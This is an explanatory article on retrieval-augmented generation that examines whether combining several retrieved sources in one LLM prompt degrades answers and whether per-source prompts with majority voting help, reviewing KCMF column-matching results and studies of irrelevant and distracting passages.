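# Many Retrieved Sources in One LLM Prompt: Why Answers Get Worse, and Whether Separate Prompts with Majority Voting Help

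## Retrieved sources, joint prompts and majority votes

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches for text relevant to a question, adds it to the prompt and asks a language model for an answer. Many such programs search more than one source. They can put all the results in a single prompt (a joint prompt), or they can give the model a separate prompt for each source and return the most common answer. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *KCMF*, recommended separate prompts for matching database columns, arguing that a joint prompt gives the model too much information and leads to unexpected outputs.

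### Tokens, windows and retrieval

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that range from a single character to a whole word. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of four characters, or three-quarters of an English word, per token. The context window is the number of tokens a model can work with in one request. It has to hold the prompt, the answer and the hidden reasoning that some models produce before answering. Some windows now hold a million tokens or more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for the model of that name, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists one million, or roughly 750,000 words, for a model released in September 2026.

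The column-matching prompts of Xu and colleagues are tiny by comparison, at between about 1,000 and 1,700 tokens per query, so fitting the text in is rarely the problem. How well the model uses the text matters more. In *Context windows*, Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, an effect it calls "context rot".

Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe RAG in three steps: prepare a collection of texts, retrieve the ones relevant to the query, and give the model both the texts and the query. In their example, someone asks where the 2028 Olympics will take place. A search returns one passage from Wikipedia and another from The Sporting News, the prompt lists both under the question, and the model answers Los Angeles. Without the passages, the model would have only its parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training.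 The textbook RAG prompt is a joint prompt, since putting the passages together is the obvious thing to do.

Developers search several sources because no single one holds every answer. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit in *OmniRetrieval*, using 309 knowledge bases of four types: text collections, relational databases, property graphs, and the knowledge graph Wikidata, which stores facts as subject-predicate-object triples. Systems limited to one type scored between 14 and 18 out of 100 for retrieval accuracy, averaged over five models. These scores are low largely because the test gives each type equal weight, and a text search can do little with a question written for a database. A comparison of two systems that were not limited to one type is more informative. The system that picked the single most promising knowledge base for each question scored 40.0, while the one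 that queried a short list of candidates and then kept the relevant results scored 44.3. Searching more widely therefore helps when the system cannot tell in advance which knowledge base holds the answer.

Adding more sources to a prompt also brings in more irrelevant text. *Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs in RAG-Enhanced Healthcare LLMs* (2026) found that adding knowledge graphs did not reliably raise accuracy in tests of medical question answering, and attributed this to the unrelated facts that came with the useful ones.

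### One question, two prompt designs

Suppose a hospital wants to merge two databases. It needs to know whether the column patients-birthdate in one means the same thing as the column person-month_of_birth in the other.

The pair of columns comes from Xu and colleagues, whose worked example treats it as a match because both columns record a patient's birth information. When they gave GPT-3.5 the question alone, it answered that the columns did not match, because a month is less precise than a full date. The answer depends partly on what "match" means, and retrieved text may or may not help with that.

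The program now searches an encyclopedia (Wikipedia), a structured knowledge base (Wikidata) and a medical vocabulary (SNOMED CT). Imagine that Wikipedia yields a paragraph on birthday customs, Wikidata a line defining a date of birth as a day, month and year, and SNOMED CT a line listing date of birth among the details of a patient record. The joint prompt would look something like this:

> Do these two columns hold the same information? Answer only yes or no.
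>
> Column A: patients-birthdate, the patient's date of birth.
>
> Column B: person-month_of_birth, the person's month of birth.
>
> Text 1 (Wikipedia): birthday customs around the world …
>
> Text 2 (Wikidata): a date of birth consists of a day, a month and a year.
>
> Text 3 (SNOMED CT): a patient record includes the date of birth.

The per-source design uses three prompts, each with the first three lines followed by one of the texts. If the model answers "no" to the prompt with the Wikipedia text and "yes" to the other two, the program returns the majority answer, "yes".

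With per-source prompts, the paragraph on birthday customs can spoil at most one answer, whereas in the joint prompt it sits beside the two useful lines and may affect how the model uses them. But a prompt containing only the Wikidata line tells the model that a date of birth contains a month and gives it no information about patient records. If the question requires both facts, no per-source prompt contains enough to answer it, and counting the answers afterwards will not combine the facts. The per-source design also uses more tokens, because every prompt repeats the question and the instructions.

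### The voting rule and what it leaves open

Write a₁, …, aₙ for the answers to the n prompts. The vote returns the answer a that maximizes the number of prompts i with aᵢ = a:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the two answers agree and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of agreements. In the example, "yes" scores 2 and "no" scores 1.

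This is strictly a plurality rule, since the winner needs more votes than any other answer but not more than half. With two possible answers and an odd number of valid votes, the winner always has a majority. The rule also needs answers that a program can compare, which is easy for "yes" and "no" but much harder for a paragraph of free text, where someone has to define when two answers agree. It gives every source the same weight, so the paragraph on birthday customs counts as much as the medical vocabulary.

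Three yes-or-no votes can tie only if one is missing. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) lists three ways to handle a tie: declare that there is no consensus, query the model again until the tie breaks, or pick one of the leading answers at random. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) chooses the tied answer with the higher total of model-stated certainty. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) uses three different models as judges and breaks ties by a fixed order of priority, with the largest model first. Per-source voting could similarly rank the sources, for instance by placing the medical vocabulary ahead of the encyclopedia.

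An output may contain no usable vote for two main reasons. The model may abstain, writing that the given text does not settle the question. Xiao and Zhu show a prompt that lets the model write "No answer!" when the retrieved texts are insufficient. The output may also be malformed, meaning that a program cannot parse it because it breaks the required format, as when the model compares the two columns at length without answering yes or no. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026), a study of logical reasoning, counts only usable outputs and marks the question wrong if there are none. Xu and colleagues count a malformed output as a "no".

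These choices can decide the result. Suppose the model abstains on the Wikipedia prompt, answers "yes" to the Wikidata prompt and produces something unparseable for SNOMED CT:

| Rule | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore abstentions and malformed outputs | yes 1, no 0 | yes |
| Ignore abstentions, count malformed outputs as "no" | yes 1, no 1 | tie |
| Count both as "no" | yes 1, no 2 | no |
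| Require two valid votes for the same answer | yes 1, no 0 | unresolved |

The same thing happens in real data. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) examines groups of four votes in which a model compares two candidate answers and may also declare a tie. One possible group has one vote for the first candidate, none for the second, two for a tie and one malformed output. The ordinary rule returns a tie, but a rule that discards ties and malformed outputs gives the win to the first candidate. On a pool of 40 items judged by a Qwen model, accuracy changed by −1.88, +7.97 or −4.69 points between settings, depending on which of three counting rules was used. The pool is too small for the exact figures to carry much weight, but the sign of the effect changed with the counting rule.

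### Different evidence or repeated samples

Per-source voting resembles an older technique called self-consistency and is easily confused with it. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) gave a model a single prompt, sampled 40 answers with some randomness in the wording and reasoning, and used the formula above to return the most common one. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% with a single answer to 74.4%. Weighting each answer by the probability the model gave it, adjusted for length, made almost no difference (74.1%), because the model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong answers.

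Self-consistency samples several answers to the same prompt, so the evidence stays the same. Per-source voting gives each prompt different evidence and normally takes one answer from each. Xiao and Zhu class self-consistency as output ensembling, which combines several answers to one prompt. Per-source voting fits their category of prompt ensembling, which combines the answers to several prompts for the same task, though their examples mostly vary the wording or the demonstrations, not the facts supplied.

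Repeated sampling and per-source voting should correct different mistakes. If the model makes a random reasoning error in one attempt out of five, repeated sampling will usually outvote it. If the Wikipedia paragraph misleads the model, the vote may confirm the error, because all 40 samples come from a joint prompt that contains the paragraph. Per-source voting confines the paragraph to one vote in three, but three votes offer little protection against random errors. Neither method does much about an error the model makes on every prompt, such as misunderstanding what "match" means.

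Comparing one answer from a joint prompt with a vote over three per-source prompts changes both the arrangement of the evidence and the number of attempts. A cleaner test runs the joint prompt three times and takes a majority vote over those answers too.

### Five classes of context

Whether a passage helps or harms depends on its content, and researchers commonly sort context into five classes. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is", which should end in "Berlin". The last column applies the same classes to the birth columns, with "yes" as the correct answer.

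| Class | What the text does | Germany example | Birth-column example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Contains the correct answer | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | Both columns record when a patient was born. |
| Counterfactual | Asserts a competing answer | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | The birthdate column records the patient's first visit. |
| Related | States the same kind of fact about something else | "The capital of France is Paris." | The two columns for date of death match. |
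| Irrelevant | Makes sense but concerns an unrelated subject | "Computers are useful." | Rivers carry sediment to the sea. |
| Random | Has no connected meaning | "Calculator." | Lamp. |

A distractor is a passage that does not support the correct answer and may pull the model away from it. Distractors can come from any of the last four classes, but they are not equally harmful, and a related sentence can even help by showing the model what kind of answer to give.

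The classes suit laboratory prompts better than search results. Xiao and Zhu give an example of failed retrieval in which the question concerns the 2028 Olympics and the passage describes the 2024 Games in Paris. That passage is related to the question and easy to mistake for an answer. The paragraph on birthday customs doesn't fit neatly into any class. It shares a topic with the question, so it is not strictly irrelevant, but it states no comparable fact about another pair of columns. Search engines rank text by its resemblance to the query, so many of their mistakes are probably similarly hard to classify. Results for sentences about computers or rivers may therefore not apply directly to RAG.

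### Precision, recall and F1

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of column matching because true matches are rare. In one of the test sets that Xu and colleagues used, only 8 of 2,964 candidate pairs were true matches. A program that answered "no" every time would be right on 99.7% of the pairs but would find none of the matches.

Precision is the share of reported matches that are right. Recall is the share of true matches that the program found. With GPT-3.5, the full system of Xu and colleagues reached a precision of 28.0% and a recall of 87.5% on this set, which corresponds to 25 reported matches, 7 of them correct, and one true match missed. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

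$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 7}{25 + 8} \approx 0.42$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a system cannot get a high F1 by reporting everything or almost nothing. The always-"no" program finds no true matches and scores 0. With so few true matches, a single decision can also change the score noticeably. If the system had rejected one of its 7 correct pairs, F1 would have fallen from 0.42 to 0.375.

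Combining sources in one prompt may itself make answers worse, or the harm may come from something that tends to accompany it, such as poor passages or a longer prompt. Even if combining sources is the cause, separating them may not repair the harm. If only the medical vocabulary holds the answer, a joint prompt at least gives the model that answer, while under per-source voting, two answers from prompts without the evidence can outvote the one from the prompt that contains it.

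## The test behind the claim: matching database columns

The advice to give each source its own prompt comes from KCMF (Knowledge-Compliant Matching Framework), a system that Xu and colleagues released in 2024 and revised in February 2025. Most of their tests used gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, a version of GPT-3.5 from November 2023. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They are still worth examining because the claim about overfull prompts originated with KCMF, and its only support is a test of output format and a citation to an experiment on something else.

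### How KCMF decides whether two columns match

KCMF uses only the names and descriptions of columns, since privacy rules often prevent access to the patient records. It asks the model a yes-or-no question about every possible pair of columns. Because models interpret "match" differently from database engineers, the prompt asks whether records in one column could be transformed and stored in the other. It then tells the model to check, in order, whether the columns can hold the same type of data, whether their tables have the same meaning, and whether the columns refer to the same concept. The answer is yes if all three are true and no otherwise. A few worked examples show the model how to apply these rules.

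Retrieval starts with GPT-3.5 picking out the technical terms in the two descriptions. A second call drops the terms unrelated to databases or medicine, and the program looks up the rest. Results from Wikidata and Wikipedia can be long, so GPT-3.5 condenses them to at most 1,000 words. SNOMED CT is a hierarchy of medical terms and contains little prose, so the program builds sentences from it. It takes the best-matching entry, samples up to three narrower terms listed beneath it, and writes that the broader term includes each of them. The program also collects descriptions of tables from elsewhere in the two databases. Finally, GPT-3.5 summarizes the two columns using the retrieved text, and the program puts this summary at the start of the model's reasoning.

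Per-source voting, which Xu and colleagues call Inconsistency-tolerant Generation Ensembling (IntGE), comes next. They expected it to stop the sources from interfering with one another, keep each prompt short and outvote the occasional malformed output. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each token, to 0, so differences among the three votes on a pair come almost entirely from differences in the prompts.

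The prompts hold little retrieved text. In Xu and colleagues' cost breakdown for a later model, GPT-4o-mini, retrieved text accounted for 199 of 1,683 tokens per query on one test set and 23 of 1,135 on another. Even if those figures cover a single source, combining three sources would add only a few hundred tokens. If joint prompts did make GPT-3.5 perform worse, the content of the added text is a more likely cause than its length.

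The sources were also less strictly separated than the description suggests. For the two column-matching test sets, one prompt held Wikidata text and the table descriptions, another held Wikipedia text and the SNOMED CT sentences, and the last held the SNOMED CT sentences alone. Two of the three prompts therefore included SNOMED CT, and two votes are enough to decide the outcome.

### The all-in-one test

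To test whether voting helped, Xu and colleagues built an "all-in-one" version of KCMF that puts text from every source into a single prompt and takes a single answer. They ran both versions on Synthea, the test set with 8 true matches among 2,964 column pairs, and counted the well-formed and malformed final outputs. For the voting version, they also counted the cases where other votes overruled a malformed one. The all-in-one version did poorly, and voting reduced the number of malformed final outputs. Xu and colleagues show the counts only in a chart and report no F1 score for the all-in-one version.

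So the test that supports the advice measured format, which has little bearing on accuracy here. KCMF counts malformed outputs as "no", the right answer for 2,956 of the 2,964 pairs, so a malformed output can lower the score only on one of the eight true matches. If 100 outputs of the all-in-one version were malformed and spread evenly over the pairs, the expected loss would be about a quarter of one match. Some malformed outputs might even improve the score by replacing a false "yes". A high count of them therefore does not imply a low F1, though they are still a nuisance in an automated workflow.

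The test also changed two things at once. The all-in-one version merged the sources and had no vote, so it had one chance to produce a usable answer, while the other version had three. If every call had an independent 10% chance of returning malformed output, whatever the prompt, at least two of three calls would fail only 2.8% of the time. Voting would then look much better even if the per-source prompts were no better than the joint one. Giving both versions the same number of calls would remove this advantage, provided the joint prompts varied a little, because an identical prompt at temperature 0 mostly returns the same output.

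### Eight true matches

Xu and colleagues do report F1 for several other arrangements of sources on Synthea. The scores look far apart until one works out how many column pairs lie behind them. Accuracy gives the number of errors, meaning false alarms plus missed matches, and F1 then gives the number of matches found:

$$\text{errors} = (1-\text{accuracy})\times\text{pairs}, \qquad \text{matches found} = \frac{F_1\times\text{errors}}{2\,(1-F_1)}$$

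The best arrangement had an accuracy of 0.9936 and an F1 of 0.4242, which means it found 7 matches and made 19 errors. It missed one true match, so the other 18 errors were false alarms. The same calculation produces whole numbers for the other arrangements. In the table, semicolons separate the prompts.

| Retrieved text in each prompt | Calls in the vote | F1 | Matches found (of 8) | False alarms |
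|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | 1 | 0.3125 | 5 | 19 |
| Wikidata; Wikipedia; SNOMED CT | 3 | 0.3158 | 6 | 24 |
| none; Wikipedia; SNOMED CT | 3 | 0.3529 | 6 | 20 |
| none; Wikipedia + SNOMED CT; SNOMED CT | 3 | 0.3889 | 7 | 21 |
| Wikidata; Wikipedia + SNOMED CT; SNOMED CT | 3 | 0.4242 | 7 | 18 |

The second row, with three named sources in three prompts, is the closest to the per-source voting that KCMF advises. It did hardly better than a single prompt with Wikidata, finding one more match but raising five more false alarms and using two more calls. The best result came from an ensemble in which one prompt combined two sources. In two pairs of rows, the only difference is whether the Wikipedia prompt also held the SNOMED CT sentences, and F1 was higher with the combined prompt both times (0.4242 against 0.3158, and 0.3889 against 0.3529). If combining sources overloads a prompt, F1 should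 have been lower. But the gain may have come from letting the SNOMED CT sentences influence a second vote, so this is weak evidence in favor of combining sources.

In an earlier version of KCMF, however, without the summary step, the joint prompt did slightly worse than either source alone, as Xu and colleagues would predict. A prompt with the SNOMED CT sentences scored 0.2927, a prompt with Wikidata scored 0.2857 and a prompt with both scored 0.2667. Each was a single call, so the number of attempts can't explain the difference. All three found 6 of the 8 matches, but the joint prompt gave 31 false alarms among 2,956 non-matches, compared with 27 for SNOMED CT and 28 for Wikidata.

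Differences of this size could easily be luck. If the best ensemble found the same five matches as the Wikidata prompt plus two more, its advantage in recall comes from only two column pairs. If each pair were equally likely to favor either system, both would favor the same one half the time. An exact 95% confidence interval for the share of true matches found runs from 47% to nearly 100% for a system that finds 7 of 8, and from 24% to 91% for one that finds 5 of 8.

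Small changes to the prompt that had nothing to do with sources moved the scores at least as much. When Xu and colleagues went from three worked examples to four at one stage of development, false alarms fell from 64 to 30, though one true match was lost. The three rules made an even larger difference, cutting false alarms from 79 to 19. KCMF gains far more from defining "match" than from the way it arranges its sources.

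Xu and colleagues also reported only the best of five runs for their main results on Synthea, including the 0.4242. This inflates the scores, and the inflation grows with the variation between runs. They mention this practice only for the main results, so the other rows of the table may or may not show the best of five runs too.

Their second column-matching set, MIMIC, has 6,408 pairs and 13 true matches. On this set, they report an accuracy of 0.9944 and an F1 of 0.6207 for KCMF with GPT-3.5. That accuracy means 36 errors, which would limit F1 to at most 0.42, so the two figures cannot describe the same set of answers. One may be a misprint, or they may come from different runs. The discrepancy does not affect the case for separate prompts, because the voting ablations do not include MIMIC, but it is another reason not to rely on the third decimal place.

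### A larger test set

The third test set, MedMentions Matching (MMM), has 10,736 pairs of terms from medical abstracts, enough to show a modest difference. The task is to decide whether the two terms in a pair refer to the same concept, and in 736 pairs they do. Xu and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by keeping the true matches that looked least alike and the non-matches that looked most alike. In this test, each prompt held text from only one source, and they ran each setting once.

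| Retrieved text in each prompt | Calls in the vote | F1 | Matches found (of 736) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | 1 | 0.7387 | 506 | 128 |
| Wikipedia | 1 | 0.7684 | 501 | 67 |
| SNOMED CT | 1 | 0.7767 | 506 | 61 |
| Wikidata; Wikipedia; SNOMED CT | 3 | 0.7748 | 504 | 61 |

Three variants of the ensemble scored between 0.7675 and 0.7758. One variant, which replaced the Wikidata prompt with a prompt containing no retrieved text, tied for the best ensemble score. None of the ensembles beat the SNOMED CT prompt on its own.

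Even so, this is Xu and colleagues' best evidence for voting. The Wikidata prompt produced about twice as many false alarms as the other two, and the vote removed the excess. A developer who happened to choose Wikidata would have got an F1 of 0.74, while one who voted over all three sources would have come within a fifth of a point of the best source without knowing which it was. Voting protected against a bad choice of source, but it required three times as many final calls.

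It is less clear how much the retrieved text itself mattered. In the later tests with GPT-4o-mini, retrieved knowledge added 0.2 points to F1 on MMM, compared with 6.7 points on Synthea. Xu and colleagues report no results for a joint prompt on MMM, the only set large enough to compare the two designs.

### The citation for flooded prompts

Xu and colleagues cite two papers on how models handle familiar and distracting input, but only one work for the claim that combining retrieved knowledge floods the prompt. That work, *Schema Matching with Large Language Models* (Parciak, Vandevoort and colleagues, 2024), involved no retrieved knowledge. Its experiments varied how much of two databases a prompt described, using nine pairs of medical tables with 1,839 possible column pairs and 49 true matches. The smallest prompts described one column from each table and asked about that pair. The largest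 described every column of both tables and asked for all the matches at once. Two intermediate designs compared a single column from one table with all the columns of the other.

They scored each design in three ways. F1 is the average over the nine pairs of tables, using the median of five runs for each. Decisiveness is the share of column pairs that received a clear yes or no. The standard deviation shows how much F1 varied from run to run.

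| Columns described (first table, second table) | F1, GPT-3.5 | F1, GPT-4 | Decisiveness, GPT-3.5 | Decisiveness, GPT-4 | Std. dev., GPT-3.5 | Std. dev., GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, one | 0.241 | not run | 0.996 | not run | 0.141 | not run |
| One, all | 0.398 | 0.518 | 0.123 | 0.967 | 0.074 | 0.031 |
| All, one | 0.388 | 0.580 | 0.218 | 0.992 | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| All, all | 0.376 | 0.469 | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.160 | 0.094 |

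With GPT-3.5, the prompts with the least information did worst. They found about 10 of the 49 matches, while the design with all columns of the first table and one of the second found about 35. They also scored below the 0.335 of a simple program that compares three-letter sequences in the column names. Parciak and colleagues dropped the least-information design before moving to GPT-4 because it performed poorly and was expensive.

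The fullest prompts also did worse than the intermediate ones. For GPT-3.5 the gap is 0.012 to 0.022, which is small compared with a standard deviation of 0.160. For GPT-4 it is 0.049 to 0.111, which is more convincing. So there is some evidence that putting two whole tables in one prompt makes results worse.

But the fullest prompts gave the model much more work as well as more information. For the largest pair of tables, with 17 and 23 columns, the model had to judge 391 column pairs in a single prompt. It also had to answer with a list of pairs, while the intermediate designs needed only a list of names. Parciak and colleagues think the format and the number of decisions probably explain the weaker results. KCMF's joint prompt has neither feature, since it requires only one yes-or-no answer however many sources it contains.

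Parciak and colleagues counted any column pair that the model did not mention as undecided, so the drop in decisiveness from 0.996 to 0.021 does not necessarily mean that the model was overwhelmed. With the fullest prompts, GPT-3.5 gave a clear answer on roughly 33 of the 1,839 pairs and proposed about 30 matches. It seems to have listed the matches it saw and left out the hundreds of non-matches. Omitting a non-match has no effect on F1. GPT-4 did the same with the fullest prompts, although it gave an answer on nearly every pair in the intermediate designs.

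Parciak and colleagues also used voting. They sent every prompt three times, took the majority answer for each column pair, and repeated the whole experiment five times. All the figures in the table therefore include a three-way vote over identical prompts, yet the fullest prompts were still the least stable for both models. This voting was self-consistency, since all the votes were based on the same evidence. The experiment does not test whether votes over different evidence would have been steadier.

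Parciak and colleagues did combine results from different prompts, by taking every match that either of two designs proposed. With GPT-3.5, pooling the two intermediate designs recovered 40 of the 49 matches, more than any other combination, but it produced about 184 candidates for a person to check and lowered F1 to 0.351. They recommend this combination anyway, because an engineer can reject a wrong candidate more easily than find a missing one. A majority vote instead reduces wrong candidates at the risk of losing correct ones, because it discards any match that only one prompt supports.

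Changing the model mattered more than most changes to the prompt. When the prompt contained all columns of the first table and one of the second, moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 raised F1 from 0.388 to 0.580. The KCMF results are similar. With GPT-4o, the system found 7 of Synthea's 8 matches with 15 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.4667. Xu and colleagues did not compare separate prompts with a joint prompt on GPT-4o, so any harm the joint prompt did with GPT-3.5 may have been smaller or absent with the newer model.

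### Splitting the task too finely

Later work on the same kind of task found that separate prompts did clearly worse. In *LLMATCH*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) matched pairs of whole databases, the second of which had up to 39 tables and 432 columns. For each table in the first database, they either described all the tables of the second database in one prompt or wrote a separate prompt for each of them. The single prompt scored higher on all seven pairs, with an average F1 of 0.31, compared with 0.23 for separate prompts. On the pair that links Synthea to OMOP, a standard format for medical records, the single prompt scored 0.23 and the separate prompts scored 0.10.

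Wang and colleagues also capped the number of words in a prompt, so the program had to split large tasks into several prompts. F1 dropped when the cap was tight and leveled off once the whole database description fit into one prompt. They attribute the drop to splitting the task. An example from their introduction suggests how this can happen. One table holds people's addresses and another holds shops' addresses. A model that sees only the shop table may match its address column to a customer's address because the better candidate isn't in the prompt.

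A third arrangement beat the other two on every database pair and raised the average F1 to 0.47. The model first chose the tables that looked relevant, between four and seven on average, and a second step asked for matches using descriptions of only those tables. Removing irrelevant material therefore helped, although separating material that belonged together had made the results worse.

These prompts contained database descriptions, as in the experiments of Parciak and colleagues, and each separate prompt covered different columns, so there was nothing to vote on. The result therefore does not refute per-source voting over retrieved text, but it is evidence against a general rule that shorter and narrower prompts are better. A model can usually use a Wikipedia paragraph about birthdays and a SNOMED CT entry about patient records separately, but it needs to see two tables together when both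 are candidates for the same match.

KCMF offers a reasonable argument for making several calls and voting when a developer uses a GPT-3.5-era model and needs a strict output format, at least if the developer can't force the model to keep to that format. It doesn't show that a joint prompt leads the model to wrong answers more often. Synthea could hardly have shown this under any test design, because it has only eight true matches, so only a near-total failure of the joint prompt would have stood out from chance.

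## Experiments that add irrelevant or misleading passages

The all-in-one test of KCMF changed both the arrangement of the text and the number of answers. A simpler experiment is to keep the question fixed, insert some text and check whether the answer changes. Such experiments show that the harm depends mostly on the content of the inserted text. Random passages do little harm, but a passage that seems to answer the question can lead the model to answer wrongly even when it could answer correctly without the passage.

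### Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 grade-school arithmetic problems, such as how far somebody's neighbor rides to the bus station. When writing out its reasoning, OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a model from the GPT-3 family, solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. Accuracy was lower when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem (63.1%) than when it was on another topic (80.7%).

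The drop from 95.0% is probably somewhat inflated. Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve in the original wording, so even a harmless rewording would have led to some wrong answers. This selection doesn't explain the gap between the two kinds of sentence, because both were added to the same problems.

Self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over 20 samples per problem, raised accuracy substantially, to 88.1%, even though the irrelevant sentence was still in the prompt. The errors it caused were therefore partly random, and voting removed many of them without splitting the prompt.

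That model is long obsolete, but newer models have the same weakness. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built synthetic arithmetic problems with precisely controlled distractors. Irrelevant text led models to choose wrong reasoning steps and make arithmetic errors, although training on strong distractors made them more resistant.

### Random passages

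Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, ran a similar experiment on RAG. They used questions that people had typed into Google and gave each model the gold passage, a piece of Wikipedia that contained the answer. They then added up to 18 other passages of about 100 words each. Some were distractors from the top of the search results, and others came at random from a collection of 21 million passages. These are the accuracy figures for Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, with the gold passage placed next to the question:

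| Passages added | Distractors | Random passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| 1 | 42.8% | 48.6% |
| 4 | 38.0% | 52.2% |
| 14 | 41.2% | 58.6% |

The prompts in each row are about equally long, so the difference between the columns comes from the content of the passages. A single distractor lowered accuracy by more than 13 points. Fourteen random passages seemed to help slightly, a surprising result that gave the paper its title. When Cuconasu and colleagues added random passages to ordinary search results, accuracy rose by as much as 35% in relative terms, or about 7 points. But random passages didn't always help. Another model, Falcon, fell from 43.3% to 37.0% with eight random passages, and Llama 2 fell to 35.3% with 14 when the gold passage was farthest from the question.

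Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced the benefit and traced most of it to the prompt. The original instructions asked for an answer of at most five tokens and offered a code for "no answer", and the program cut off every output after 15 tokens. Many outputs were truncated answers or needless refusals, and these failures were more common when the prompt held only the gold passage. Adding almost any text therefore seemed to help. The newer Llama 3 scored only 14.6% with the gold passage alone, because it often filled its answer with placeholder text such as underscores, but 68.7% with 12 random passages.

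The benefit disappeared when Mazuryk and colleagues used a normal chat format, allowed 100 tokens of output and dropped the "no answer" code. Fourteen random passages then lowered the accuracy of five models by 0.2 to 2.6 points, from starting levels between 81% and 87%. Those passages totaled about 1,400 words, several times what combining KCMF's sources would have added to a prompt. If a joint prompt of that length makes answers much worse, random passages are unlikely to be the reason.

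Mazuryk and colleagues tested the better prompt only with the gold passage next to the question, the most favorable position. The instructions mattered about as much as the passages. With a second wording, 14 random passages raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by 2.2 points and lowered Llama 2's by 5.0.

### The distracting effect

A passage that resembles an answer is more dangerous than a random one, and Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, proposed a way to measure how much more. They give the model a question *q* and a passage *p* that doesn't answer it. The prompt tells the model to answer from the passage, or to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage has no answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model fails to abstain:

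$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

A score of 0 means the model is certain to abstain, and a score of 1 means it is certain to answer. The score doesn't measure whether the answer is wrong. A model that learned the answer in training may ignore the instruction and answer correctly, which also raises the score, so Amiraz and colleagues use it mainly to compare passages for the same question.

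They looked for highly distracting passages in three ways. One was to take the best search results that lacked the answer, with or without a reranker, a second model that reorders the results. Another was to steer the search away from the answer. Search systems of this type represent texts as lists of numbers, or vectors, and look for passages whose vectors resemble the question's. Amiraz and colleagues subtracted the vector of the correct answer from that of the question:

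$$E_{\text{new}} = E_Q(q) - \lambda E_D(a)$$

Here *E_Q* and *E_D* turn the question *q* and the answer *a* into vectors, and λ sets how strongly the search avoids the answer. Setting λ to 1 worked best. In the third method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote passages that discussed a related topic, described a hypothetical situation, denied a wrong answer or tentatively suggested one. With all three methods, a separate model helped filter out passages that contained or implied the correct answer.

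Ordinary search with a reranker produced the most distracting passage, alone or tied, for 52% of the questions. Irrelevant results near the top of the ranking were more distracting than those further down, and reranking made the top ones even more distracting. Passages that mislead a search engine apparently tend to mislead the language model too. Better search should return fewer irrelevant passages, but the ones that remain may be more distracting.

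Models also tend to agree on which passages are distracting. Across seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the rank correlations between their scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.76, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Amiraz and colleagues conclude that the effect depends mostly on the passage and little on the model, which seems too strong for correlations of this size. In one of their examples, the question is which film features the song "On the Road Again", and the passage calls *Smokey and the Bandit II* a common but mistaken answer. The passage's distraction score was 1.0 for Falcon-3-3B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B.

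When the prompt also contained the gold passage, a hard distractor (a score above 0.8) lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 11.5 points, averaged over both orders of the two passages. A weak distractor (below 0.2) lowered it by 0.5 to 5.4 points. The 70-billion-parameter model lost the least accuracy to hard distractors, but its 5.9-point drop is still substantial.

Amiraz and colleagues then trained two Llama models on 800 questions with hard distractors. The largest gain in overall accuracy over training on ordinary search results was 7.6 points (7.5% in the abstract). Most of that gain came from questions where none of the five passages contained the answer. Accuracy on those rose from 20.7% to 35.0%, while accuracy on questions with a relevant passage rose only from 55.1% to 58.7%. The larger model became slightly worse at using relevant passages on some tests. A third of each test set consisted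 of hard distractors chosen by the same methods as the training data, which probably inflates the result.

For per-source voting, the definition of the distracting effect matters more than the training result. Amiraz and colleagues measure the effect with one passage in the prompt, which matches a per-source prompt whose source lacks the answer. If that source is a hard distractor, the model has more than an 80% chance of voting when it should abstain. Separate prompts keep the distractor away from the gold passage, but a model that sees only the distractor can't use the gold passage to correct its answer.

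### Models that reason before answering

Newer models often reason at length before they answer, which might help them discard irrelevant text. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models with either a random document or a hard distractor, written by a language model for the question, added to the prompt. The table shows scores on three question-answering tests for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, both from 2025.

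| Model and test | Nothing added | Random document | Hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, SealQA | 65.6 | 65.1 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MultihopRAG | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MuSiQue | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, SealQA | 60.4 | 53.4 | 37.6 |
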